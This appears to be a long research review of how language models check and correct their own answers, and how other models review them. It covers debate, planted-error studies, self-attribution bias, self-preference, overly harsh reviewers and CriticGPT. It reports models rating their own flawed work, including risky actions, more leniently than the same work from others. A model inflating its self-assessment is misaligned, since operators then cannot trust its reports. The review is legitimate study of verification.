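A review can fail to fix an answer without doing any damage. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) recorded what happened each time a model changed an answer. They tested models from four families on four benchmarks: GSM8K, two harder sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions. The models either reviewed their own answers or debated in groups of three for five rounds. In all 14 combinations with enough data, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

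That figure alone doesn't show whether review lowers accuracy, because it leaves out how many of the changed answers were right to begin with. Suppose a model changes 100 answers and 70 of the new ones are wrong. If all 100 were wrong before, the model has corrected 30 and accuracy rises. If 40 were right before, the model has corrected 30 but made 40 wrong, so accuracy falls.

The debates raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%, even though 84% of its changed answers were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 5.4 points on GPQA Diamond. Five of the eight debates changed accuracy by less than 2 points, and one, with a very small Llama model, lowered it by 9 points.

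Nilayam and colleagues argue that adding reviewers or rounds cannot raise expected accuracy as long as most changed answers are wrong, but their own AIME result counts against this. They suggest that the accuracy gain on AIME came from something like a majority vote, since most of it arrived in the first round of debate, when two copies with the right answer could outvote the third. That may well be so, but a gain from voting would still be a benefit of having more reviewers.

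They also report that fewer than 2% of changes were to correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with their self-review results. GPT-4.1 made 126 changes to its GPQA answers over three runs, and about 43 of the new answers were correct, but accuracy fell by 2 points, or about 12 answers. Unless the scoring program failed to read some of the revised answers, the model must have replaced about 55 correct answers with wrong ones, which would be 44% of its changes.

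### Checking inside a single pass

In all of these experiments, researchers asked for a review after the model had answered. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before answering, often go back over their work unprompted, so a separate self-review may repeat a check they have already made.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of checking by planting errors. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model inserted a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written it. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15, then noticed that the multiplier should be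 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

Only some of the models often recovered in this way. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 96.4% on GSM8K normally and 89.3% with the planted errors. The other six models lost an average of 61.6 points. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, still answered 43.1% of the problems correctly with the planted errors, down from 96.4%.

QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, scored 66.4% when it had written the opening itself and 24.0% when another model had, apparently because an unfamiliar style did not trigger its usual checking. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a model may notice planted errors more easily than its own, because it would have been unlikely to write the planted steps itself.

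In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied natural errors, using 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They found where the model first reached an answer in each solution and checked whether further reasoning changed it. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. The reflections used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

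These percentages understate the value of checking. When the first answer is right, a good reviewer should confirm it, since there is nothing to correct. A model may also catch mistakes before it reaches its first answer, and this method counts those catches as part of getting the first answer right. But the models directed their effort poorly, reflecting more on easy problems than on hard ones. Stopping the reasoning early saved 24.5% of the tokens and reduced accuracy by no more than 2.9%.

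A sudden change of approach during reasoning is not a good sign either. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million solutions, mostly from small models, and found that the model switched strategies partway through 6.3% of them. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a small Qwen model was right in 14% of the solutions with a switch and 33% of those without. Part of this gap arises because models switch more often on problems they find hard. The gap shrank to about 8 percentage points when attempts at the same problem were compared.

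The researchers then asked the model each question again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong answers (50,574) and damaged about 23% of the right ones (23,500). Accuracy rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At these rates, a second attempt would lower accuracy for a model that starts above about 50%. A larger Qwen model in the same study was right about 66% of the time and would lose about 7 points, although a better model would probably have better rates.

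The gain was larger on questions where the model's token probabilities showed the most uncertainty. An operator might therefore do better to ask the model to check its work only when its first answer seems unreliable. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* tested rules that used features of the first answer to decide whether to revise it. Always revising cut Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, while a selective rule raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, however, always revising would have raised a Qwen coding model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the selective rule left it at 56.1%. These results are exploratory because the records don't establish that the researchers tuned and tested every rule on separate questions.

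### Training a model to check itself

Prompting only uses the checking ability a model already has. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SCoRe, a method that instead rewards a model during training for correcting itself well. On MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes, the trained model's second attempt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5% before the training, but it had mainly learned to leave right answers alone. The share of problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%.

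Kang and colleagues found that simply training on text that contains self-checking improved models' first answers much more than their ability to correct mistakes. They trained two small models on solutions that contained either one candidate answer or six. Training on six answers made the models about 4 points more accurate than training on one, with 3.75 of those points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

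*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to judge their own solutions did so much more accurately, and also got better at solving problems. Training only on solving problems did little to improve how well they verified answers and sometimes made it worse. When models without verification training used their own verdicts to adjust a majority vote, accuracy barely rose at best and fell by up to 3.6 points.

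Mathematical proofs are harder to check, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty steps and may have no final number to compare with an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in the same pass tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. The model could still improve the proof when given the verifier's criticism.

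The researchers first trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier rewarded only for predicting the score can give a bad proof the right mark while inventing the faults. To prevent this, they trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by this checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

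The model that wrote the proofs then had to assess each one. If its output followed the required format, its reward was

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (quality of the self-assessment)

A model that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect receives a reward of 0. If it gives the same proof a score of 0 and explains the flaws accurately, it receives 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives the full reward of 1. The formula gives the model some reward for accurately assessing a bad proof, but much more for finding the flaws early enough to fix them.

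After this training, repeated self-review improved the model's proofs. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the proofs got substantially better as the limit on attempts rose from one to eight. The proofs the model scored highest were also much better than average. The team's own verifier marked these proofs, so the result is less independent. Human experts graded the best-known results, in which the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90.

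The competition results, however, required far more than a single self-review. The system began with 64 proofs of each problem and reviewed each proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews per problem before the first revision. One model wrote and reviewed all the proofs, but in separate calls, so the process resembles a large panel of reviewers more than a model rereading its draft.

### Agents that can run tests

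An agent with tools can test its work instead of relying on its own opinion. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer, on 89 tasks such as repairing a program or setting up a server. The researchers identified when each agent first had a complete solution, recreated the computer's state at that moment and ran the official tests on it. They could then compare the results of the agent's own checks with whether the solution was right.

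The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases, although their standard instructions did not tell them to. The first round of checks exposed an error in 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of those. About 93% of the errors the checks reported came from wrong solutions, but only 52% of the solutions that passed the agent's own checks were right.

| Agent | First complete solution right | Wrong solutions whose error a check exposed | Exposed errors repaired | Final solution right |
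|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

The stronger agents exposed a smaller share of their errors, probably because their remaining mistakes were subtler, but they were much better at repairing the ones they found. The 61% overstates how often agents noticed their errors, because Luo and colleagues counted an error as exposed if the evidence appeared on the screen, even if the agent overlooked it. Some of the failed repairs are therefore cases where the agent didn't notice the error.

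Even so, accuracy rose by an average of 25 points after the first complete solution, far more than in most of the experiments without tools. For GPT-5.5, only about 19 points of the 29-point gain came from repairing errors that the first checks exposed. The rest must have come from work that continued after those checks had missed an error. An agent that keeps working gets new information from the result of every command it runs.

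Training improved this kind of checking too. When a weaker model learns from a stronger one, it usually trains on the stronger model's complete solutions, so it only sees the stronger model check its own, better work. Luo and colleagues instead had the weaker model write the first solution and the stronger one check and repair it, then trained the weaker model only on the stronger model's part. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 46.4% to 63.3%, compared with 55.1% after training on the stronger model's complete solutions. On tasks that all versions of the model could solve, the version trained on checks and repairs also used about a fifth fewer tokens in total than the original, because it needed fewer rounds of commands.

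### What another self-review could add

If a model has already checked its work, the remaining errors are ones it missed or could not fix, so asking it to look again without new information has limited room to help. When Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small reasoning model, reviewed its GSM8K answers again, it corrected 27 but made 31 right ones wrong, lowering its total from 1,220 right answers to 1,216. The test cut off about half of the model's initial reasoning at 1,024 tokens, so the result may not apply to a model that has finished checking.

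Results for Gemini 3 Pro give a better idea of what a strong model might gain. In the study by Stav and colleagues, self-review raised its score on the multiple-choice BBEH questions from 84.0% to 85.1%. It repaired 25% of the wrong answers and damaged 3.5% of the right ones. At those rates, a model that started at about 88% would have gained nothing. Self-review took two more calls per question, one to criticize the answer and one to revise it. Stav and colleagues suggest that a model that already corrects itself while reasoning has less to gain from a separate revision. SAT was again an exception, as self-review damaged no right answers and raised the score from 97% to 100%.

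A second review can improve results more when it includes a new check. Nearly half of the solutions that passed the terminal agents' own checks were wrong, so a different test could still find many errors, while repeating the same test would usually give the same result.

A new check can also ask a new question about text the model already has. The experiments above scored the models' answers to the task, and the models' own checks looked at the same thing. A support agent that reasons before replying may likewise check only that its draft does the task, and never compare it with Monday's message. Asking "Is this reply correct?" would probably lead it to repeat those checks. Asking it to list every promise the company has made to this customer and compare each one with the draft gives it a check it may not have made, and this is easier than writing the reply.

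## Experiments that change whose work it appears to be

When a model misses an error in its own answer, it may lack the knowledge to notice the error, or it may have that knowledge and not use it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing whose work the answer appears to be. Chat software labels the text in a model's context with roles, such as "user" for a person's messages and "assistant" for the model's own replies. These labels are tokens, so they affect the model's probabilities like any other text. An experimenter can move a faulty answer from the assistant role to the user role without changing its wording. If the model corrects the error only when it appears in the user's message, it had the knowledge but didn't use it on its own answer.

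### Errors planted in the model's own reply

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used three sets of faulty answers. One had 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. For another, GPT-4.1 put one mistake into each of 1,313 GSM8K solutions, and a second model confirmed that the faulty steps led to a wrong answer. The last had 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that models had really made. Each error appeared either in the user's message, to which the model wrote a reply, or at the start of the model's own reply, which it then continued. Tsui defines the blind spot as

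blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is zero if a model corrects an error equally often in both places, and 100% if it never corrects the error in its own reply. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The table shows how often models reached the right answer.

| Problems | 14 open models: error in user's message | 14 open models: error in own reply | 14 open models: own reply plus "Wait" | Claude Sonnet 4: error in user's message | Claude Sonnet 4: error in own reply |
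|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% | 99.7% | 42.7% |
| GSM8K | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% | 97.4% | 65.5% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% | 87.7% | 57.6% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, which would leave it at about 7%. The models therefore had most of the knowledge they needed to correct the errors. But every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so it doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. In the experiment by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, a similar cue damaged about 23% of right answers.

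The blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Tsui could not test most other closed models because their developers do not let users write the start of a reply. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own reply with reasoning off, 79.3% with "Wait" and 89.4% with reasoning on.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can make a small gap in correction rates look large. On the harder mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18.1% of errors in the user's message and 2.0% of those in its own reply, which is a blind spot of 89% but a gap of only 16 percentage points. On trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot, at 57%, but a larger gap, also 57 points.

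The 64.5% also poorly predicts what an operator would gain by presenting a model's drafts as someone else's. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of those corrections might have occurred on any second attempt, since the test had no ordinary self-review for comparison. When errors were planted, the model could usually have solved the problem itself, but a model's natural errors are concentrated on problems it finds hard.

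### Adding a request to check

Tsui did not ask the models to check the error in their own replies. In the 1 + 1 example, the model ended its reply after "3". This setup is closer to checking within a single pass than to self-review.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its reasoning and name any mistake. In the other conditions, they gave the same instruction but also repeated the claim in a user's message, as a calculator's output, or in a block labelled as memory. The tests covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each.

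In 10 of the 12, at least one of the outside labels significantly raised the share of replies that named and rejected the error. With the memory label, that share rose from 16.7% to 70.0% for Qwen2.5 72B on arithmetic, and from 53.3% to 93.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Repeating the claim inside the Qwen model's own reasoning raised the share by only 6.7 points, so repetition alone does not explain the improvement. Setting the claim apart with brackets or other markers that named no role raised the share by 17 to 23 points, so part of the effect seems to come from separating the claim from the surrounding text. Warning the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the share to 3.3%.

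Final answers changed much less than these figures suggest. The models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the earlier mistake, and the changes in final accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance with 30 problems. Silent recalculation may be enough for a single agent that revises its own draft. But a harness that uses a reviewer's report to decide whether to send a reply needs the reviewer to identify the error. The size of the effect also applies only to difficult cases, because Chen and colleagues kept only problems on which the model had failed to correct the claim without being asked.

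A model may scrutinize a claim labeled as coming from outside less if it is told to trust the source. The researchers inserted a wrong claim into problems that Qwen2.5 72B had solved correctly. The model adopted the claim about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but only 3.3% of the time when it appeared in memory. When told to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the model adopted the claim 70% of the time. A support desk that tells its reviewer to trust the agent's case notes could similarly lose the benefit of the outside label.

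### Why generating an error might hide it

One possible explanation is the training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the examples that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. The median example contained none in ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. A model trained on polished answers gets few examples of a writer stopping to correct their own reply.

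Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with self-corrections reduced its blind spot by an average of 76%. On the GSM8K problems, the share of errors it corrected in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy on errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also makes the blind spot smaller. If that accuracy had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have fallen from 97% to 44% instead of 35%.

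Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models. Tsui compared each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, when the same error was in its own reply and when it was in the user's message. The average difference is the direction in which activations change with the role. Shifting the activations toward the "user" side while Llama processed an error in its own reply raised correction on GSM8K from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the role affects correction in that model, though the shift closed less than half of the gap. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works through a different mechanism.

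Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. Suppose an error changes the model's internal state by a small amount δ. For each step of generation, a matrix describes how a change in one state alters the next. The product of these matrices is F, so the change at the end is roughly F·δ. The spectral radius ρ is the size of F's largest eigenvalue, the greatest factor by which F scales a change without altering its direction. Applying F repeatedly makes the change fade if ρ is 0.8, but makes some changes grow if ρ is 1.3.

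Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. They say the model carries its own error forward in its internal state, which makes the faulty continuation seem at least as probable as the right one. An error from someone else arrives as text, and the model can judge it against a context that the error has not yet distorted.

This explanation does not fit the experiment it is meant to explain. Tsui planted the errors in both conditions, so the model generated neither and processed both as text in its context. The theory also includes a threshold for how strongly a word such as "Wait" must disturb the internal state, κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). The proof first derives the opposite inequality, then reverses it without an adequate reason. The blind spot is supposed to occur when ρ is 1 or more, but the threshold is then zero or negative, so any word would pass. The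 paper's check on "Wait" assumes that ρ is 0.95, a value at which the theory predicts no blind spot.

The measurements also cover only four models. Two ordinary text models had ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, while two reasoning models had ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. Any property that separates reasoning models from ordinary ones would fit these results. The paper reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across the four models, but their individual figures average 35.7%. The spectral account is best treated as a conjecture, with much less support than the explanation from training data.

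### Self-attribution bias

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.1 Opus, rate the same work more favorably when the conversation presents it as their own. In the code-correctness test, a model wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked.

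The model rated the patch in one of three conditions. In the same-turn condition, it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. In the previous-turn condition, the patch was in its previous reply and the user then asked for a rating, as in ordinary self-review. In the baseline, the user's message at the start of a new conversation contained the patch, as in a fresh-context review.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counted as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. With 10 good patches and 10 bad ones, there are 100 pairs of one good and one bad, so the baseline AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to ranking one pair wrongly. AUROC fell to 0.92,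 or eight wrong pairs, in the previous-turn condition and to 0.89, or 11 wrong pairs, in the same-turn condition.

The AUROC fell because the model raised its ratings of bad patches more than its ratings of good ones. Adding a point to every rating would have left the order of the patches, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. An operator therefore can't fix the problem just by requiring a higher score to pass. At a support desk, for example, a bad draft might get 5 out of 10 in a new session but 8 in the conversation that produced it, which would rank it above a good draft that gets 7 in both.

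Khullar and colleagues also found more lenient ratings in several settings that involved security risks or harmful actions.

The bias was strongest when the model had written the work itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. This suggests that the format of the question alone doesn't explain the more lenient ratings. Tests on work the agent didn't write can therefore mislead operators. A broadband company might test its self-review on old replies written by staff, find that it works well, and then get worse results when the agent reviews its own drafts.

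In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a model's predictions of what came next were more certain after it read its own text than after it read text from other models, even when all of them had been told to write as a pirate or a scientist. This greater certainty could act as a cue to authorship, but the result doesn't show that the cue causes more lenient ratings.

This result and Tsui's may well reflect different failures, which could explain why they seem to conflict. Tsui's models overlooked planted errors that they had not written, but they only had to continue a reply, and many had learned to end one without checking it. Khullar's models had to give a rating, so they could not skip the judgement. A model may fail to start a check, and may still rate its own work too highly when it does check.

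When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before giving a rating, more reasoning sometimes reduced the bias, but not consistently. Tsui, by contrast, found that reasoning models have little blind spot. The results may differ because reasoning makes a model more likely to start a check but does not ensure that its verdict is fair.

### Telling the model who wrote the work

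Khullar and colleagues found that statements about who wrote a draft, such as "another assistant wrote this", made little difference, so an operator is unlikely to remove the bias by adding one. When they put a patch in a new conversation and varied only the stated author, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale. Placing the model's own patch in its earlier reply had a much larger effect.

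Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, confirmed this on a wider range of models. They kept proposed answers identical and changed only the line that named the author. Across 40 model versions, answers labelled as the model's own scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale than answers labelled as another model's. In a matched test of correction, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the test was too easy to reveal a difference. Results were similar on harder public questions, where final accuracy after a wrong suggestion differed by 0.11 percentage points between the labels (interval −1.25 to 1.45) in the main group of 18 versions.

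Even a tenth of a point could change which of two close drafts a reviewer prefers, but it is too small to explain the results of Khullar and colleagues. An operator who wants to change apparent authorship should change where the draft appears in the conversation. Song's fresh-context review does this by starting a new session, although Song did not measure the blind spot directly.

The draft can be moved without losing evidence such as Monday's refund promise. The broadband company's harness could copy the whole conversation into a user message as a transcript, with the draft at the end, and ask a new session to check the draft. The reviewer would have the same information, but the draft would not appear as its own last reply. None of these experiments tested a long transcript or a conflict between two messages, so the benefit in this case remains a reasonable guess.

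### Self-preference between competing answers

Self-preference is the tendency of a model acting as an LLM judge to choose its own answer over another model's more often than the quality of the answers justifies. It involves two different pieces of work, whereas self-attribution bias concerns the same work presented as the model's own or as someone else's. Self-preference matters when a harness asks several models for drafts and one of those models picks the winner.

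Self-preference is harder to measure because a model may choose its own answer simply because it is better. *Style, Not Self* (2026) handles this for computer programs by having both models judge the same pairs, without naming the authors. The measure is

Δ = P(X's program chosen when X judges) − P(X's program chosen when Y judges)

Suppose model X picks its own program 70% of the time, and model Y picks X's program 60% of the time. Much of X's apparent favouritism then matches Y's choices, and the two judges' combined self-preference is 10 points. An operator who looked only at the 70% would overestimate self-preference.

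A judge that rates answers one at a time may approve all of its own answers without favouring them, because it approves everything. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) therefore gives equal weight to how a judge treats its own answers and how it treats other models' answers, so a judge that approves everything scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

The two biases need different remedies. Moving a draft to a new session removes the conversational evidence that the model wrote it, but leaves its style unchanged. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes self-preference to familiarity, with models giving higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. If that is right, a fresh session of the same model could still prefer its own draft to a better one from another source, and a judge that wrote neither draft would be a more direct remedy.

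### When self-review is too harsh

Other experiments have found the opposite problem. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), a model reviewing its own solutions to olympiad mathematics problems rejected 35% of the correct ones. This need not contradict a bias toward leniency, because the model reviewed each solution in a separate call, where it had to accept or reject the solution and write a critique. That setup is close to the baseline of Khullar and colleagues, in which their models showed no special leniency.

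The two results also measure different things. Self-attribution bias is the difference between two ratings of the same work, and it doesn't measure whether either rating is fair. If a reviewer rejected 35% of correct solutions in a new session and 25% in the original conversation, it would be too harsh both times but still easier on work that appeared to be its own.

The task probably contributed to the harshness. The model could solve only 52 of the 100 problems, so it had little basis for judging many of the solutions. It also received only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, and a sound argument can look unjustified without its opening steps. The shortened text can't fully explain the harshness, though, because a reviewer from another model family read the same extracts and rejected very few correct solutions.

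What the prompt asks for also affects the verdict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had six reviewers judge programs under three prompts. They rejected 10.6% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they also had to explain it, and 16.0% when they had to propose a fix too. A prompt that asks for a fix may imply that there is something to fix. Models are also often harsh when they review work that isn't theirs. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test on computer hardware designs, reviewers rejected correct modules 5.5 times as often as they missed bugs, and their false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%.

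The same model can give too much weight both to its own earlier answer and to objections. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice that supposedly came from another model. When the advice contradicted the first answer, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. With the first answer hidden, contrary advice reduced the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, given the adviser's stated accuracy. Supporting advice had close to the right effect.

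Similar opposing pressures could explain why self-review seems lenient in some experiments and harsh in others. A model tends to defend a draft that appears in its own earlier reply, but being asked for criticism pushes it to find fault. If so, a support desk that moves its review to a new session and also tells the reviewer to look for problems removes the first pressure and adds the second. The reviewer may catch more broken promises, but the desk should count how many sound replies the reviewer rejects before adopting the change.

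## Experiments that swap the reviewer

A self-review in a new session still uses the model that wrote the draft. To find out how much the choice of reviewer matters, researchers have several models review the same work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes between a model checking its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from different families. Most experiments compare the first case with the last. The outside reviewer then usually differs from the writer in ability as well as origin, which makes the results harder to interpret.

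### A critic trained on planted bugs

CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT, was an early attempt at a better reviewer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors had to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. The contractors agreed with each other less when they ranked critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those rankings performed much worse.

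Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the planted bugs and 63% of the time on errors ChatGPT had made. CriticGPT also caught more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. Ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt also caught many more than the humans did, so CriticGPT's training was not the only reason for its advantage.

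The critics reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely both to mention the planted bug and to make a false claim. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating many candidate critiques and changing how strongly they favoured long ones when selecting among them, but they did not know which balance would be best in practice. Contractors who started from the critic's comments and edited them wrote more complete critiques than people working alone and made fewer false claims than the critic did alone.

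CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a substantially lower rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. In about three quarters of those flagged answers, the contractors found no serious problem.

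Planted bugs are convenient for testing reviewers because the experimenter knows where they are, but they may differ from the errors a model makes. The planted bugs in the CriticGPT data were more severe and harder for people to spot than the errors people had already caught in ChatGPT's code. The same doubt applies to the most detailed comparison of reviewing arrangements.

### The same 150 errors under ten arrangements

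Song's experiments used 30 pieces of work, each with five planted errors: a false statement, an internal contradiction, something that would fail in its intended setting, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the work, planted the errors and carried out the first four kinds of review. For the later paper, Song added GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from Google. Song ran each arrangement three times on every piece.

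The main score is F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A reviewer that lists every conceivable fault has high recall but low precision, so it gets a low F1. Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged the scores, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the two before it.

| Reviewer | What it received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
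|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, new session | Work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same conversation | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and work | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
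| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and work | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude as a sub-agent in a new session | Request and work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, same conversation, second round | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song compared the other nine arrangements with Claude's review in a new session, and only the second round in the same conversation differed significantly. GPT-5.4's lead of nearly four points could be due to chance. Flash, the cheapest model, did no better than Claude's ordinary self-review, so a reviewer from another developer is not always better.

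The first version of *Cross-Context Review* made a much stronger claim, that a new session beat all three other ways of using Claude. This came from the first of three runs, in which the new session had an F1 of 37.2%. Its F1 fell to 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two runs. Song later found that 92% of the error descriptions in one run of ordinary self-review also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that these were the model's unedited words, and excluded the run. The new session is significantly better than ordinary self-review if that run is included (p = 0.043), but without it the advantage is 1.5 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

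These data therefore don't show that a new session beats a single self-review. They do suggest that a second review works better in a new session than in the same conversation, but that comparison is flawed because Claude mostly reviewed in English in new sessions and in Korean in the original conversation, and the scoring program compared its findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. The other same-model records also lack the raw output, so Song describes them as unverified. Khullar and colleagues found a clearer benefit from moving work to a new conversation, but they measured how well ratings separated good patches from bad ones, whereas Song asked for a list of faults.

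Song also excluded 14 outside-model reviews that timed out, crashed or returned output the software could not read. Eight of them came from Flash when it received only the work. Counting those eight as reviews that found nothing lowers Flash's F1 in that arrangement from 27.0% to 24.6%. The lower figure is the relevant one for an operator whose harness sends a draft even when its review fails.

The differences between the scores are more informative than the absolute scores. The scoring program counted a finding as wrong if it described a real fault that nobody had planted, and it could credit a finding that named the right line without identifying the error.

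### Contradictions and other kinds of error

The reviewers differed more on some kinds of error than on others. The table shows recall for each kind. The three outside models in the table received the original request, while Claude in a new session received only the work.

| Planted error | Claude, same conversation | Claude, new session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
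| False statement | 50% | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Internal contradiction | 35% | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Fails in its intended setting | 18% | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| Reader could misunderstand | 18% | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Omission | 20% | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

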